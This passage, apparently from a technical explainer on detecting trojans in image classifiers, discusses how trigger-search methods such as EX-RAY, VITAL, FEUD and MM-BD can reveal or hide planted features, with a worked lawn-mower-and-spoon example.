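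Clean networks also have patches that change their answers, so finding such a patch does not prove that a network has a trojan. *EX-RAY* (2021) proposes checking resemblance to the class after the search for a patch instead of during it. The method treats a patch that changes the network's answer from one class to another as natural if it consists mostly of features that normally distinguish the two classes. If the patch contains many other features, someone probably planted it.

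This distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know how the network might fail. Reese and colleagues use "natural trojans" to mean shortcuts that a network learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass, and warn that an attacker could exploit these as well.

### What a pull towards real data can hide

A distance penalty can hide an unintended feature such as the spoon. Suppose the lawn mower score is again $3m + 2s$, and clean photographs of lawn mowers have a variance of 1 in mower features and 0.01 in spoon features. With distance in units of real variation and $\lambda = 0.5$, the best picture lies 3 units from the average in mower features and 0.02 units in spoon features.

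| Search | Mower features | Spoon features |
|---|---|---|
| Length limited to 1, no penalty | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Pull towards clean photographs of lawn mowers | 3 | 0.02 |
| Length limited to 1, normal class features forbidden | 0 | 1 |

The pull makes the spoon almost invisible, even though the network is two-thirds as sensitive to spoons as it is to mowers. The picture would still look like a good lawn mower and cause natural activations, but nothing in it would indicate that the network sometimes labels spoons as lawn mowers.

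The reference set determines how much the pull hides. VITAL, the method that matches sorted activations, uses 50 photographs of the class by default. If all of them are clean, the picture will contain no spoon, however strongly spoons affect the score. If they come from the relabelled training set, about 20 of the 50 would contain spoons, given the rate above. But someone checking another organisation's network often has only clean photographs. DeepInversion is less affected because its stored averages cover all classes together.

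A pull towards natural images in general may even help people find a trigger. FEUD pushes away from the target class during the search, then uses a diffusion model to bring the result closer to natural images. RFLA-Gen2 also combines a push with an image generator. Pushing away from the class is compatible with pulling towards natural images because forks and clownfish are natural subjects, even if they are unusual in a picture of a cicada or an albatross. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* had predicted that strongly restricted images would do well, since all the triggers were recognisable to people.

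That choice of triggers favours methods that prefer natural images. A real attacker could use a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, which a generator that draws only realistic objects would leave out or turn into something else. In that case, the numbers from the search may be more useful than its pictures. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, start from several random pictures and maximise the margin by which a class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class. They use no photographs, and the resulting pictures don't have to be recognisable. A class with an unusually large margin is the likely target of a trojan, and they found that this worked for several kinds of trigger, including faint patterns. However, Yang and colleagues point out that the margin can miss a weak trojan or raise a false alarm for a class that is naturally easy to recognise.
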